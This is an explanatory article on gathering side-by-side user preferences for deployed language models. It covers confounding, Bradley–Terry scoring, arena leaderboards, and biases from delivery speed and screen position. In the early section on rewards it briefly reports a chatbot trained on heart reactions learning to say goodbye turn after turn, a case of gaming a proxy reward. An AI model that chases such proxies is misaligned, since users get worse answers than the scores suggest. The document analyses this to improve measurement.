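# Collecting several candidate responses per user context in deployed language-model products

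## Why collect more than one response to the same request

Collecting several candidate responses per context is a way to get feedback on a language model from its users. A company has its model, or two versions of it, answer the same request twice, and learns from the user which answer was better. The *context* is everything the model receives when it answers: the user's request, the conversation so far, and any stored memory or files. The *candidate responses* are the answers the company generates for that context.

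Most feedback on chatbots and coding assistants covers a single response to each request. The user sees the response and usually doesn't react to it, and the company stores it with any reaction. Companies can collect many of these records cheaply, but the records are hard to interpret because different users tend to get different responses, and their outcomes would have differed even if the responses had been the same.

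### From reactions to rewards

The most familiar feedback tools are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists among the most common ways of collecting feedback on models in everyday use. Almost anything a user does after seeing an answer can also serve as feedback. In Meta's chatbot, users can press on a message and leave a heart. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses what programmers do with its model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe turning users' responses into training signals and releasing a new version of the model as often as every five hours. One of the outcomes they track is whether the model's edits stay in the codebase.

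The user's next message is also a signal, but usually a weak one. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from a public collection of chatbot conversations for *WildReward* and had a language model classify what the user wrote next. About 82% of these follow-ups contained no explicit feedback, 17% contained negative feedback and 1% positive.

Reactions this sparse can't train a language model directly, because training needs a score for every response the model tries. So companies use human choices or outcomes to train a second model, called a *reward model*, which gives a numerical score to a response in its context. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop, in which the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Any mistake in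 the scores therefore ends up in the model's behaviour.

Meta's use of heart reactions as training data shows how such a mistake can arise. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, one response, and a label for whether the user left a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the team oversampled messages with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. Users often leave a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When the team trained a language model to get hearts, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most aggressively trained version, which said goodbye turn after turn in some conversations.

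Goodbyes and hearts most likely occur together because both tend to come at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the user leaves the heart for the conversation rather than the goodbye. The reward model's training data contained only one response for each of those moments, so it didn't show how users would have reacted to a different one. The model could in principle adjust for the moment because it had the conversation as input, but it had no direct information about the user.

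### Experts, novices and a misleading log

Suppose half of a product's users are experts and half are novices, and that the product gives either terse answers or step-by-step ones. With terse answers experts succeed 80% of the time and novices 40%. Step-by-step answers add 5 points for both, so everybody is better off with them. But 90% of the experts got terse answers, and 90% of the novices got step-by-step ones. With 1,000 users of each kind, the log comes out like this:

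| | Terse answers | Step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 720 of 900 succeed (80%) | 85 of 100 succeed (85%) |
| Novices | 40 of 100 succeed (40%) | 405 of 900 succeed (45%) |
| Everyone | 760 of 1,000 succeed (76%) | 490 of 1,000 succeed (49%) |

Step-by-step answers have a success rate 5 points higher than terse answers in each of the first two rows, but 27 points lower in the bottom row. Experts make up 90% of the terse column and 10% of the step-by-step column, and they are 40 points more likely to succeed than novices given the same kind of answer. This difference in users alone would put terse answers 32 points ahead, and the real 5-point benefit of step-by-step answers reduces that lead to 27.

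This is *user-level confounding*, in which the same user trait affects both the response the user gets and the outcome. The rule that decided who saw which response, here the 90/10 split, is the *logging policy*. It need not be random or written down. A larger log would not help, because even with a billion users the gap would still be 27 points, only measured more precisely. Overall success in the example is 62.5%. If a company believed the bottom row and gave everyone terse answers, success would fall to 60%, whereas giving everyone step-by-step answers would raise it to 65%.

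An analyst who knew which users were experts could reweight the rows and recover the 5 points, but logs don't directly record expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, used Claude to read the transcripts and rate how expert each user seemed at the task. In a typical novice session, each prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with twelve actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, occurred in 15% of novice sessions and 28 to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or above.

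So a trait that goes with both the response and the outcome does turn up in real usage. The direction differs from the example: here the more successful users get the *longer* output, and a naive comparison would credit length with some of what expertise did. (A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could make the link look tighter than it is.)

The link between user and response can arise in several ways, some of which are product features. *ExPerT* (2026), for instance, describes a system that predicts a user's expertise from the wording of their queries and the way they type, so that the answer can be tailored to it. In a follow-up study, sixteen returning participants rated answers written for their predicted level above untailored ones. That is a good reason to build such a system, and a product that included one would produce the log in the table by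 design.

When users pick the model themselves, their choice can depend on their task and their preferences. Anthropic's March report on how people use Claude (2026) found that paying users chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. A raw comparison of Opus with a cheaper model would therefore partly compare programmers with students. The report also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, and 3 to 4 points more likely after adjustment for the task and other factors. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who prefers concise prose, chooses a model known for it, and then rates the result more favourably.

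Ratings also vary with what people expect of a model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports an experiment in which some users were told that a model was a flagship and others were told that the same model was an older, weaker one. The first group rated it higher before using it. After use, the gap was smaller but still there, although the quality of what people produced with the model did not depend on the description.

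Single responses are still useful. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 of them, using labels taken from users' follow-up messages and no pairs. On a hard test of identifying the better of two responses, it scored 69.7%, while the best conventional reward model they compared it with scored 62.8%. On an older, easier test, it trailed 86.0% to 95.1%. This is fairly strong evidence that users' reactions carry information about quality. It is less informative about confounding, because a reward model can do well on such tests and still misjudge a style of answer that mostly experts receive.

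Logged responses can be compared fairly if one model answers every user using only the context, because responses to identical contexts then differ only by chance. But a context that includes a long conversation or a stored memory hardly ever occurs twice, so a company that wants a second response to it has to generate one.

### What cancels when two responses share a context

Write the outcome for user $u$, who makes request $x$ and gets response $y$, as

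$$Y = a(u, x) + q(x, y).$$

The first term is what this user and request contribute regardless of the response, including the user's skill, patience and expectations and the difficulty of the task. The second is what the response contributes. In the example, $a$ is 80 for experts and 40 for novices, while $q$ is 0 for terse answers and 5 for step-by-step ones.

A comparison of the two columns of the log gives

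$$\underbrace{(44 + 5)}_{\text{step-by-step}} - \underbrace{(76 + 0)}_{\text{terse}} = -27,$$

where 44 and 76 are the averages of $a$ among the users who happened to get each kind of answer. Now take one user with one request and compare two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$[a(u,x) + q(x,y_2)] - [a(u,x) + q(x,y_1)] = q(x,y_2) - q(x,y_1).$$

Taking the difference between responses to the same request removes the user term. The difference is 5 for both the expert and the novice, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which user is which. This is the main argument for collecting more than one response per request.

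This cancellation requires that $a$ not depend on $y$. A user's taste for one kind of response over another does not cancel, because it changes the difference itself. The difference also still depends on the request, as it should. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the best length is shorter for a summary than for a piece of creative writing, so the company learns little about stories from a preference for the shorter of two summaries.

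In practice a user who sees two responses doesn't report two outcomes. They pick one. The standard way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Equal rewards give each of two responses a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response about 73%, whether the rewards are 3 and 2 or −7 and −8. Comparisons therefore identify only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding the same number to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and that number can differ from prompt to prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)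 describes the zero level as "arbitrary for each prompt".

The same cancellation also removes information the company would like to have, because whatever the two responses have in common drops out of the comparison. If both answers to a tax question are wrong, the user may still prefer one, and it will be recorded as the winner. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer. The company also can't tell from these choices whether the model is better at tax questions than at poems.

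Choices between responses to the same request show which response is better, but not whether any of them is good. This matters less for training than it might seem, because the language model learns which of its possible responses to a prompt to favour, and adding the same constant to all their scores doesn't change that. It matters a good deal for finding out whether the product works. A success rate from single responses, such as how often the code still runs a week later, provides information that comparisons cannot, however many are collected.

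### Three kinds of comparison

A comparison *between users* contrasts the outcome for one person who got a terse answer with the outcome for another who got a step-by-step answer. The two people can differ in everything in $a$, including expertise.

Comparing responses to different requests from one user, such as a terse answer on Monday and a step-by-step one on Tuesday, controls for the user's stable traits. But Tuesday's task may be harder, or the user may be more tired. The food-delivery company DoorDash faces a similar problem. If it showed a customer one ranking of restaurants on the first day and a different ranking on the second, the difference in orders would depend partly on how hungry the customer was each day.

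A comparison *within one context* keeps the user, the request and the moment the same and changes only the response, so all of $a$, including hunger, drops out.

Companies use three designs with real users. A *side-by-side prompt* shows a user two responses to their own request and asks which is better, so it compares whole responses within the same context. *Random assignment*, or an A/B test, uses chance to decide which version answers, and each request gets one response. This compares results between users, or between requests if the assignment is random for each request. *Interleaving* merges the outputs of two systems into one and credits each system with what the user does to its parts, so it compares those parts within the same context.

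The last two are easy to confuse because both run two systems on live traffic. Airbnb's *Beyond A/B Test* explains that in an A/B test, two groups of users each see search results from a different ranker, while in interleaving every user sees a blend of results from both. DoorDash describes interleaving to its staff as an A/B test in which all the subjects are identical twins.

In an ordinary A/B test, each user sees a response from only one version, so $a$ does not cancel for any individual user. Instead, the test assigns versions at random, rather than by expertise or taste, so that the two groups are alike on average. If the company in the example had tossed a coin for each user, experts would have made up about half of each group, and the measured success rates would have been roughly 60% for terse answers and 65% for step-by-step ones. These rates are approximate because random assignment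 doesn't balance the groups perfectly. With 1,000 users in each group, the measured gap would typically differ from the true 5 points by about 2 points.

The groups are also alike only at the start. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) points out that people who get good answers go on to ask for harder things, so two versions that begin with the same mix of requests soon receive different mixes. In Li's hypothetical case, users first ask for help with a routine email and, if the draft is excellent, come back with a difficult one. One model is at least as good as its rival on both kinds of email, but it finishes the test with a lower success rate (81% against 87%) because its better first drafts brought it more of the difficult requests.

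## Side-by-side choice prompts

A side-by-side prompt shows one user two candidate responses and asks them to pick one, so it doesn't need separate groups of users. ChatGPT displays the two responses next to each other. A user who complained about the feature on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Stupid Feature*, quoted the prompt: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Before a user sees the prompt, the company has already made several decisions that affect what it can learn from the vote.

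### From a request to a recorded vote

The company first decides which requests get a second response. Developers who use AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, occasionally get two responses and a request to choose, according to Google's *Feedback* page. Neither Google nor OpenAI has disclosed what triggers the comparison. By contrast, every request gets two responses on the French government website compar:IA, because people go there to compare models (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

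The trigger changes the average result, though it doesn't make any single comparison unfair. Suppose model A wins 80% of the votes on coding requests and 40% on writing requests. If traffic is half coding and half writing, and the company picks requests at random, A wins 60% overall. If the trigger fires three times as often for coding, A wins 70% with the same models and users.

The second response can come from a different version of the model, or from the same version run again with some randomness in its word choice. Comparing two runs of the same version can show which text a user prefers, but not which version is better. Lambert's *Preference Data* reproduces a ChatGPT screen with answers from two test versions that are very close in content. A forum user complained about a pair that differed only in a capital letter. Votes on such pairs are close to random. Both responses need to be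 generated from exactly the same context, or the vote partly measures the difference between contexts.

The product then hides which model wrote which answer, because people rate a model more highly when they believe it is a flagship. On compar:IA, users learn the models' names only after giving feedback, along with a description of each model and an estimate of the energy it used. The product should also randomize which version appears on the left. Some users may favour one side whatever it contains (the next section covers this position bias), and randomizing makes that habit help each version about equally often. Google says it records the prompt, all the responses shown, the preferred one, and details such as the model and its settings, but it doesn't mention recording the position of each response.

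Interfaces differ in how users can vote and whether they have to. Arena, a public website for comparing models (formerly Chatbot Arena), lets users declare a tie. Other interfaces ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, but Lambert notes that the researchers reduced each answer to a win or a loss when they trained the reward model. Google makes voting voluntary. According to LightOn's *Compare 2 models*, users in the comparison mode of its chat product must select one of the two responses before asking another question.

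These rules can change the result even when users' opinions stay the same. Suppose 1,000 users see a pair of responses, and 300 of them have a real preference, 180 for version A and 120 for version B. If the other 700 skip the question, A wins 60% of the votes. If the product forces them to choose and they pick at random, A wins about 53%. If they press a tie button and the company counts each tie as half a win for each side, A also gets 53%. The company therefore needs to record ties and skips separately, and to use the same buttons throughout a comparison.

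The forum user also described having to pick between two wrong answers. A "both are bad" button would record some of the information about absolute quality that comparisons leave out.

After the user votes, the product usually continues the conversation from the chosen response and drops the other one. This is simple after one exchange but becomes complicated after several.

Compar:IA publishes more of its data than the commercial products do. By February 7, 2026, it offered 104 models and had collected more than 600,000 prompts (89% in French) and 250,000 votes. Users can vote on the whole conversation and react to single messages, and they don't need an account. The lack of accounts matters less than it would in an ordinary log because the same person judges both responses, but it prevents researchers from studying how preferences differ between kinds of people or telling whether votes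 in separate sessions came from the same person.

### Turning votes into scores

A company can rank several versions with the Bradley–Terry model from the first section by giving each version a score instead of giving each response a reward. If versions A and B have scores $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, the probability that A beats B is $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$.

The company looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If version $w_i$ won vote $i$ and version $l_i$ lost it, the probability of all $n$ votes together, known as the *likelihood*, is

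$$L(\beta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(\beta_{w_i} - \beta_{l_i}).$$

Take 100 votes between A and B, of which A wins 60, and write $d$ for the gap $\beta_A - \beta_B$. The logarithm of the likelihood, which is easier to work with and peaks at the same place, is

$$\log L(d) = 60 \log \sigma(d) + 40 \log \sigma(-d).$$

Its slope is $60 - 100\,\sigma(d)$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$. The best estimate of the gap is therefore

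$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

With two versions, the model just converts the win rate to another scale, on which a 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 2.2.

With 100 votes and a 60% win rate, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.01 to 0.81, which corresponds to win rates from 50% to 69%. With 1,000 votes and the same win rate, the interval narrows to 0.28 to 0.53, or 57% to 63%. These figures assume that votes are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few heavy users cast most of them.

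The model becomes more useful when there are many versions and some pairs have not been compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the score gaps add up to 0.81, and the model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. That prediction can be wrong. If the company then compares A with C and the votes split evenly, perhaps because C is good at the things A is bad at, the model cannot reproduce all three results with a single score per version. With 100 votes per pair, the best fit has A beating B 53% of the time, B beating C 53% of the time and A beating C 57% of the time, which is somewhat wrong for every pair.

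The weekly leaderboard on compar:IA uses Bradley–Terry scores fitted to both the conversation votes and the message reactions. Termignon and colleagues warn that a model's position depends partly on the mix of prompts and the kinds of people who take part. Schools and universities use the site widely, and science and education make up about 32% of its prompts, so a model that explains homework well has an advantage there that it might not have among office workers.

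### Two agents in the user's own code

Public comparison websites are a problem for programmers because most of what matters about a coding request is in their own files. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) introduced a side-by-side prompt called Arena Mode on January 30 in the company's code editor, Windsurf. The user types a request as usual, and two coding agents with hidden model names work on it in the user's own codebase. The user can choose which models to test or let the editor pick at random from a group such as "fast models" or "smart models". The user then votes for the better agent, and the vote counts towards both a personal and a global ranking.

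A coding agent's response includes its changes to files, so two agents working in one folder would overwrite each other's work. Windsurf gives each model its own worktree, a separate working copy of the code. The user can run and inspect both results before choosing, which is a much better basis for a vote than reading two answers.

Arena Mode collected 40,000 votes in its first week. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reported several surprising results, from which the company's product manager concluded that "the people want speed". Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast, two small, fast models, both beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each did better when set to think less.

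These results depend heavily on the voting rules. Public arenas usually hold back the faster answer until the slower one is ready, so that users compare only the content. Arena Mode lets users vote as soon as one agent has finished, if its work is good enough for them. Users who vote early are choosing between finished work and waiting, so their votes don't show how good the slower agent's work would have been. Cognition doesn't report how many votes came early. The best evidence that speed affects votes comes from the results for one model at two thinking levels, but even these can't distinguish impatience from extra thinking that didn't improve the code. Cognition found both explanations in its own testing.

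Cognition also had a stake in the outcome. Its own fast model, SWE-1.5, beat Claude Haiku. The company acknowledged that this could look biased, and pointed out that it had used Arena's published ranking method and released its confidence intervals.

The later results make the early upsets look less dramatic. Cognition renamed Windsurf to Devin Desktop in June (*Windsurf is now Devin Desktop*, 2026), and Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) gives final ratings as of June 30. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry scale multiplied by about 174, so the gap of 0.41 from the example would be about 70 points. The last column of the table uses the standard Elo formula to convert each rating into the share of votes that the top model would win against that opponent.

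| Model | Final rating | 95% interval | Predicted win rate of Claude Opus 4.6 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,098 | ±14 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,081 | ±19 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,058 | ±18 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,031 | ±23 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,015 | ±30 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,011 | ±18 | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 953 | ±28 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 937 | ±28 | 72% |
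| Grok Code Fast 1 | 911 | ±28 | 75% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 nearly tied, and Grok Code Fast 1 came last of the thirteen models listed. Gemini 3 Flash, which had beaten Gemini 3 Pro in February, finished ahead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by less than the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro and SWE-1.5 aren't in the final list, so it's unclear whether their early results held. Speed evidently helped some models, but not enough to put any of them at the top.

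The differences are also small in practice. Even the last model would win about a quarter of its contests against the first, which fits Cognition's earlier observation that no model won more than 80% of the time. Kimi K2.6, in fifth place, has an interval of ±65 points and could belong almost anywhere in the upper two thirds of the list. The leaderboard doesn't include the total number of votes or break the results down by task, so a Java programmer can't tell which model is best at Java. The personal ranking could help, though few people will cast the hundreds of votes needed to make it reliable.

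### Ranking versions, training a reward model and routing requests

A ranking helps a company decide which version to release. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the measures it looks at when it tries a new model on a small number of users before launch. To make that decision, a company needs enough votes on a mix of requests that resembles its real traffic, but it doesn't need to know why a version won.

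A reward model uses the same likelihood for a harder job. Instead of one score per version, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ reads the context and the response and produces the score. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{l})\big),$$

where $y_i^{w}$ is the response the user chose in context $x_i$ and $y_i^{l}$ is the one the user rejected. The network has to score responses that nobody has voted on, so it must work out from the votes what it was about the chosen texts that people liked.

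In the coding and writing example, a ranking gives version A a lead of 0.41 over B because A wins 60% of the votes overall. A reward model trained on the same votes can learn that A's responses lead by 1.39 on coding requests (an 80% win rate) and trail by 0.41 on writing requests (a 40% win rate). Training against that reward model could improve the language model in both areas by moving its code towards A's and its prose towards B's. But if A also uses more bullet points than B, the reward model may attribute A's wins on code to the bullet points, and the language model will then learn to produce them. A company that only ranks the two versions can't make this mistake, because a ranking doesn't attribute votes to features of the responses.

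Ranking models and training a reward model also call for different pairs of responses. Two runs of the same model are useless for ranking, but they are good training data for a reward model because they show the kinds of responses that the language model must learn to choose between. Lambert notes that preference data works best for training when the responses come from the current family of models, since each model's responses have their own patterns. A company that trains on votes therefore has to keep collecting them as its model changes. If users vote for an agent because it finished first, its speed should count in a ranking, but a reward model that reads only the text will attribute the win to something in the text.

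Licences can also limit how others use votes. compar:IA lets anyone analyse the votes on responses from proprietary models and use them for evaluation, but its terms don't allow training on those responses. Commercial companies generally say less about how they use votes. OpenAI said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data served as a reward signal in its GPT-4o update of April 2025, but did not say whether side-by-side votes did. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who gives feedback allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even after opting out of training in general. The page gives the thumbs buttons as its example and doesn't mention side-by-side votes.

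A company can also use votes to train a *router*, a system that decides which model should answer a request. In the coding and writing example, a router that sent code to A and prose to B would please more users than either model alone. The company needs to know how users' preference between the models varies with context, but it doesn't need to score individual responses.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it combined a fast model and a slower reasoning model behind a router of this kind. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switch models, "preference rates for responses", and measured correctness. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the preference rates came from side-by-side prompts or from ratings of single responses, how many there were, how heavily they were weighted relative to the other two signals, or whether users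 took into account the longer wait for the reasoning model.

The source of those rates matters because the router sends hard questions to the reasoning model and easy ones to the fast model, which confounds model quality with question difficulty. If OpenAI compared ratings of the single responses users received, the reasoning model would look worse than it is. Users who switch models are also unrepresentative, since many of them were presumably unhappy with the first answer. Side-by-side votes would avoid both problems, as long as the company sometimes showed answers from both models to the same request.

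OpenAI has since withdrawn most of this automatic routing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported, citing WIRED, that the company had removed it for free users and those on the cheapest subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that the company retired automatic switching to the reasoning mode for Plus and Pro subscribers on September 14, 2026, except for safety purposes. Those subscribers now choose how long the model thinks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a Business plan setting that still lets ChatGPT decide.

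### After the first turn

The votes described so far compare two responses to one request, but many conversations are longer. In Arena Mode, the average conversation lasts three to six turns. The user can send each follow-up message to both agents, or continue the two conversations separately with different messages.

Either way, the two agents stop sharing a context as soon as the second turn begins. Say a user asks both to fix a bug, and one changes three lines while the other rewrites the whole module. The user then sends both the same message asking for tests, but the first agent has to test a small change and the second has to test a new module. If the second agent's tests are worse, that may be because it writes worse tests or because it had more to do.

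In the notation of the first section, let $c_1 = (x, y_1, m_1)$ be the context in one branch at the second turn, made up of the original request, the first response and the user's follow-up, and let $c_2 = (x, y_2, m_2)$ be the context in the other. If the agents now respond with $z_1$ and $z_2$, the difference in outcomes is

$$[a(u, c_1) - a(u, c_2)] + [q(c_1, z_1) - q(c_2, z_2)].$$

At the first turn, the left bracket was zero because both responses had the same context. Now it contains any difference in how hard the remaining work is and in how patient the user feels after what each agent has done. Sending both agents the same follow-up helps by making $m_1$ equal to $m_2$, but $y_1$ and $y_2$ still differ. The right bracket has also changed, since each response now has to suit a different situation.

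Branching widens the gap. Users may ask the agent that did well for something more ambitious, so a single comparison can have the problem Li described for A/B tests, in which better answers attract harder requests. Information can also leak between branches. If a user learns the cause of a bug from one agent and mentions it to the other, the second agent gets credit for the first one's discovery.

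When two conversations begin with the same user and request but then diverge, a vote at the end still fairly measures which agent the user would rather have had for the whole job, including the follow-ups that the agent's own first response made necessary. This is arguably the better way to rank agents, since people care about finishing the job. It also gives an agent credit for a clarifying question that looks unhelpful at first but saves time later.

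A single vote between two whole conversations is poorly suited to training a reward model. It covers perhaps five responses on each side, and the user may have decided based on just one of them. A company that labelled every response in the winning conversation as better than its counterpart would mislabel some of them, and from the second turn on it would be comparing responses to different contexts. It could instead treat each conversation as one long response to the first request. That comparison is valid, but the "response" then includes messages the user wrote. Reactions to individual messages, like those on compar:IA, help identify what the user liked, but responses after the first turn still have different contexts.

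Alternatively, a product can return to a single conversation after every vote. In Windsurf, clicking "X is better" discards the other conversations, and the user's next message goes to all the selected models, which continue from the chosen conversation. The final ratings from Devin also come from votes in which the chosen response replaces the other and the next turn continues from it. Each vote then compares responses to the same new context, so a five-turn conversation can produce five comparisons.

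This repair has its own drawbacks. At the second turn, one model continues from its own work while the other continues from a different model's work, which may be harder. The later contexts also all follow responses that users liked at first sight, so the company doesn't learn how a model recovers from a bad start. If a clarifying question loses the first vote, the editor discards that branch, and the company can't see whether the question would have led to a better result. It also can't observe delayed outcomes in the discarded branch, such as whether its code would still have worked a week later.

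## What can bias a choice between two responses

When a user compares two responses to the same request, the user's skill and the task's difficulty are the same for both, but the vote can still mislead the company in two ways. The responses may appear at different speeds or in different places on the screen, so the user partly judges the presentation. Different responses may also suit different users, so the result depends on who votes and what they ask about.

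### The same text, streamed or shown at once

Chatbots usually *stream* an answer, showing the text on the screen while the model writes it. Some services also keep a *cache*, a store of earlier answers that they can reuse when somebody repeats a question. On compar:IA, a cache that didn't work as intended created a natural experiment on whether how an answer is delivered affects votes, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed in *Worth the Wait*.

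From March 2026, when a visitor's opening prompt was one that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a fresh one. To make a replay look like streaming, the code split the stored text into about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them. But the server cut a pause short whenever the other model produced text. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

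Across 1,005 decisive votes, meaning votes that picked a winner rather than a tie, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points compared with a fresh answer to the same prompt (standard error 4.4 points, 95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34). Replays won 22% of their direct matchups against fresh answers.

Chen and colleagues also compared votes on 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their votes when the site streamed them and 29% when it replayed them, which suggests that the stored answers didn't lose simply because they were worse. Delivery wasn't randomized in this second comparison, since a text has to appear fresh before the site can store it. But the comparison holds the wording fixed, which the random draw only balances on average, and the two results agree closely. Leaving out prompts that depend on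 the date, for which stored answers could have gone out of date, only reduced the main estimate to 24.7 points.

Visitors could attach reasons to their votes. They called a replayed text "complete" 23 points less often than the same text streamed, and they called it "superficial" 12 points more often and "incorrect" 7 points more often. Delivery had caused the preference, but the reasons they gave were about content, so a company that asked its users to explain their votes would not have noticed the problem.

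In their description of the site, Termignon and colleagues say they had expected faster responses to get more votes because they might seem more fluent or reliable. The opposite happened, perhaps because people value an answer more when they can watch the work behind it, or because they find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace. The votes fit both explanations equally well.

To put delivery into the outcome equation, write $\delta(d)$ for the effect of showing a response in manner $d$. The difference between two responses to one request is then

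$$[q(x,y_2) - q(x,y_1)] + [\delta(d_2) - \delta(d_1)].$$

The user term $a$ cancels as before, but the second bracket is zero only if both responses arrive in the same way. Suppose two models are equally good, and the product replays 20% of one model's answers and none of the other's. If replaying an answer always lowers its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points, the first model wins about 45% of decisive votes instead of 50%. This is a deficit of about 36 Elo points, roughly twice the gap between the top two coding models in Devin's final ratings.

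The remedy is to deliver both responses in the same way, for instance by streaming stored text at the pace of newly generated text. A company can also record how each response appeared and adjust for it afterwards. Chen and colleagues recommend either approach for public leaderboards, though nobody has yet tested whether a slower replay removes the penalty.

Delivering both answers the same way makes the comparison fair, but the delivery can still lower the ratings of both. When both answers in a conversation were replays, the thumbs-up rate for each was 1.4 percentage points lower than when both were fresh, from a base of 5.6%. A vote between two replays can't show this loss because it affects both.

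The size of the penalty may not carry over to other products. Only repeated prompts were eligible for the draw, and many of them were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. Ten prompts accounted for 62% of the eligible answers. But the penalty also appeared with less trivial answers. It was 48 points where the two answers averaged more than 1,500 characters.

### Slow answers and the questions users don't ask

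A replay is an extreme case. More often, both answers stream and one takes longer. Simply comparing fast and slow answers can't isolate the effect of speed on the choice, because slow answers also tend to be longer and to come from reasoning models.

Chen and colleagues first worked out how much longer each answer took than was typical for its model and length. They then looked at days when a model was slow for everyone else, since a busy provider delays answers for reasons unrelated to the visitor's question. This method assumes that a provider's load affects visitors only through the wait, which isn't quite right because answers on busy days contained slightly less reasoning text.

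Response time had no detectable effect on votes. When a busy provider doubled the time an answer took, the answer's chance of winning changed by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points (95% interval). But across 324,029 conversations, doubling the response time lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. A similar pattern appeared in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which each user talked to one model at a time.

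A company that relied only on votes could slow down both versions and see no change in the results, even as its users asked fewer questions. Matched delivery can't fix this, because the delay is the same for both versions. The company has to track follow-up questions separately, and even then a drop is ambiguous, because some people stop asking when they have their answer.

These results don't contradict the early success of fast models in Windsurf's Arena Mode, where users could vote before the slower agent had finished, so a quick answer let them get on with their work. Whether faster responses get more votes probably depends largely on whether the interface makes everyone wait for the slower one.

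### Position on the screen

The largest measured position bias in a language-model product comes from code completion. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-editor extension that shows two suggested completions, one above the other. Users press Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. The extension ordered the models randomly and displayed both completions at the same time, so neither quality nor speed could favour the top position. Users still chose the top completion 86% of the time.

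Users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. Six seconds is too long for a reflex, so the easier keystroke probably doesn't explain why users favored the top completion. Many may have read it, found it good enough and accepted it without reading the other.

Other interfaces show no such bias. On compar:IA, where the answers appear side by side and neither is easier to choose, the left-hand answer won 50% of decisive votes when both were fresh and 49% when both were replays. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second of two responses almost exactly half the time in data with randomized positions. The three language models that judged the same pairs all favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Replacing users' votes with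 a model's judgments may therefore introduce a position bias that the users didn't have. But a model can judge each pair again with the order reversed, which is hard with a person who remembers the first judgment.

Random order stops position from favouring one version over another, but it doesn't recover the votes that position decided. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of users always takes the top response and the rest choose on merit, preferring version A with probability $p$. With random order, A's measured win rate is

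$$\frac{\lambda}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,p.$$

If the order is random and the top response wins 86% of the time, then $\lambda$, the share of votes that go to the top response regardless of content, must be 0.72. A version that 70% of the attentive users prefer then wins only 55.6% of the votes. The company would still pick the right winner, but it would need about thirteen times as many votes to detect the difference with the same confidence as it would if every user were attentive.

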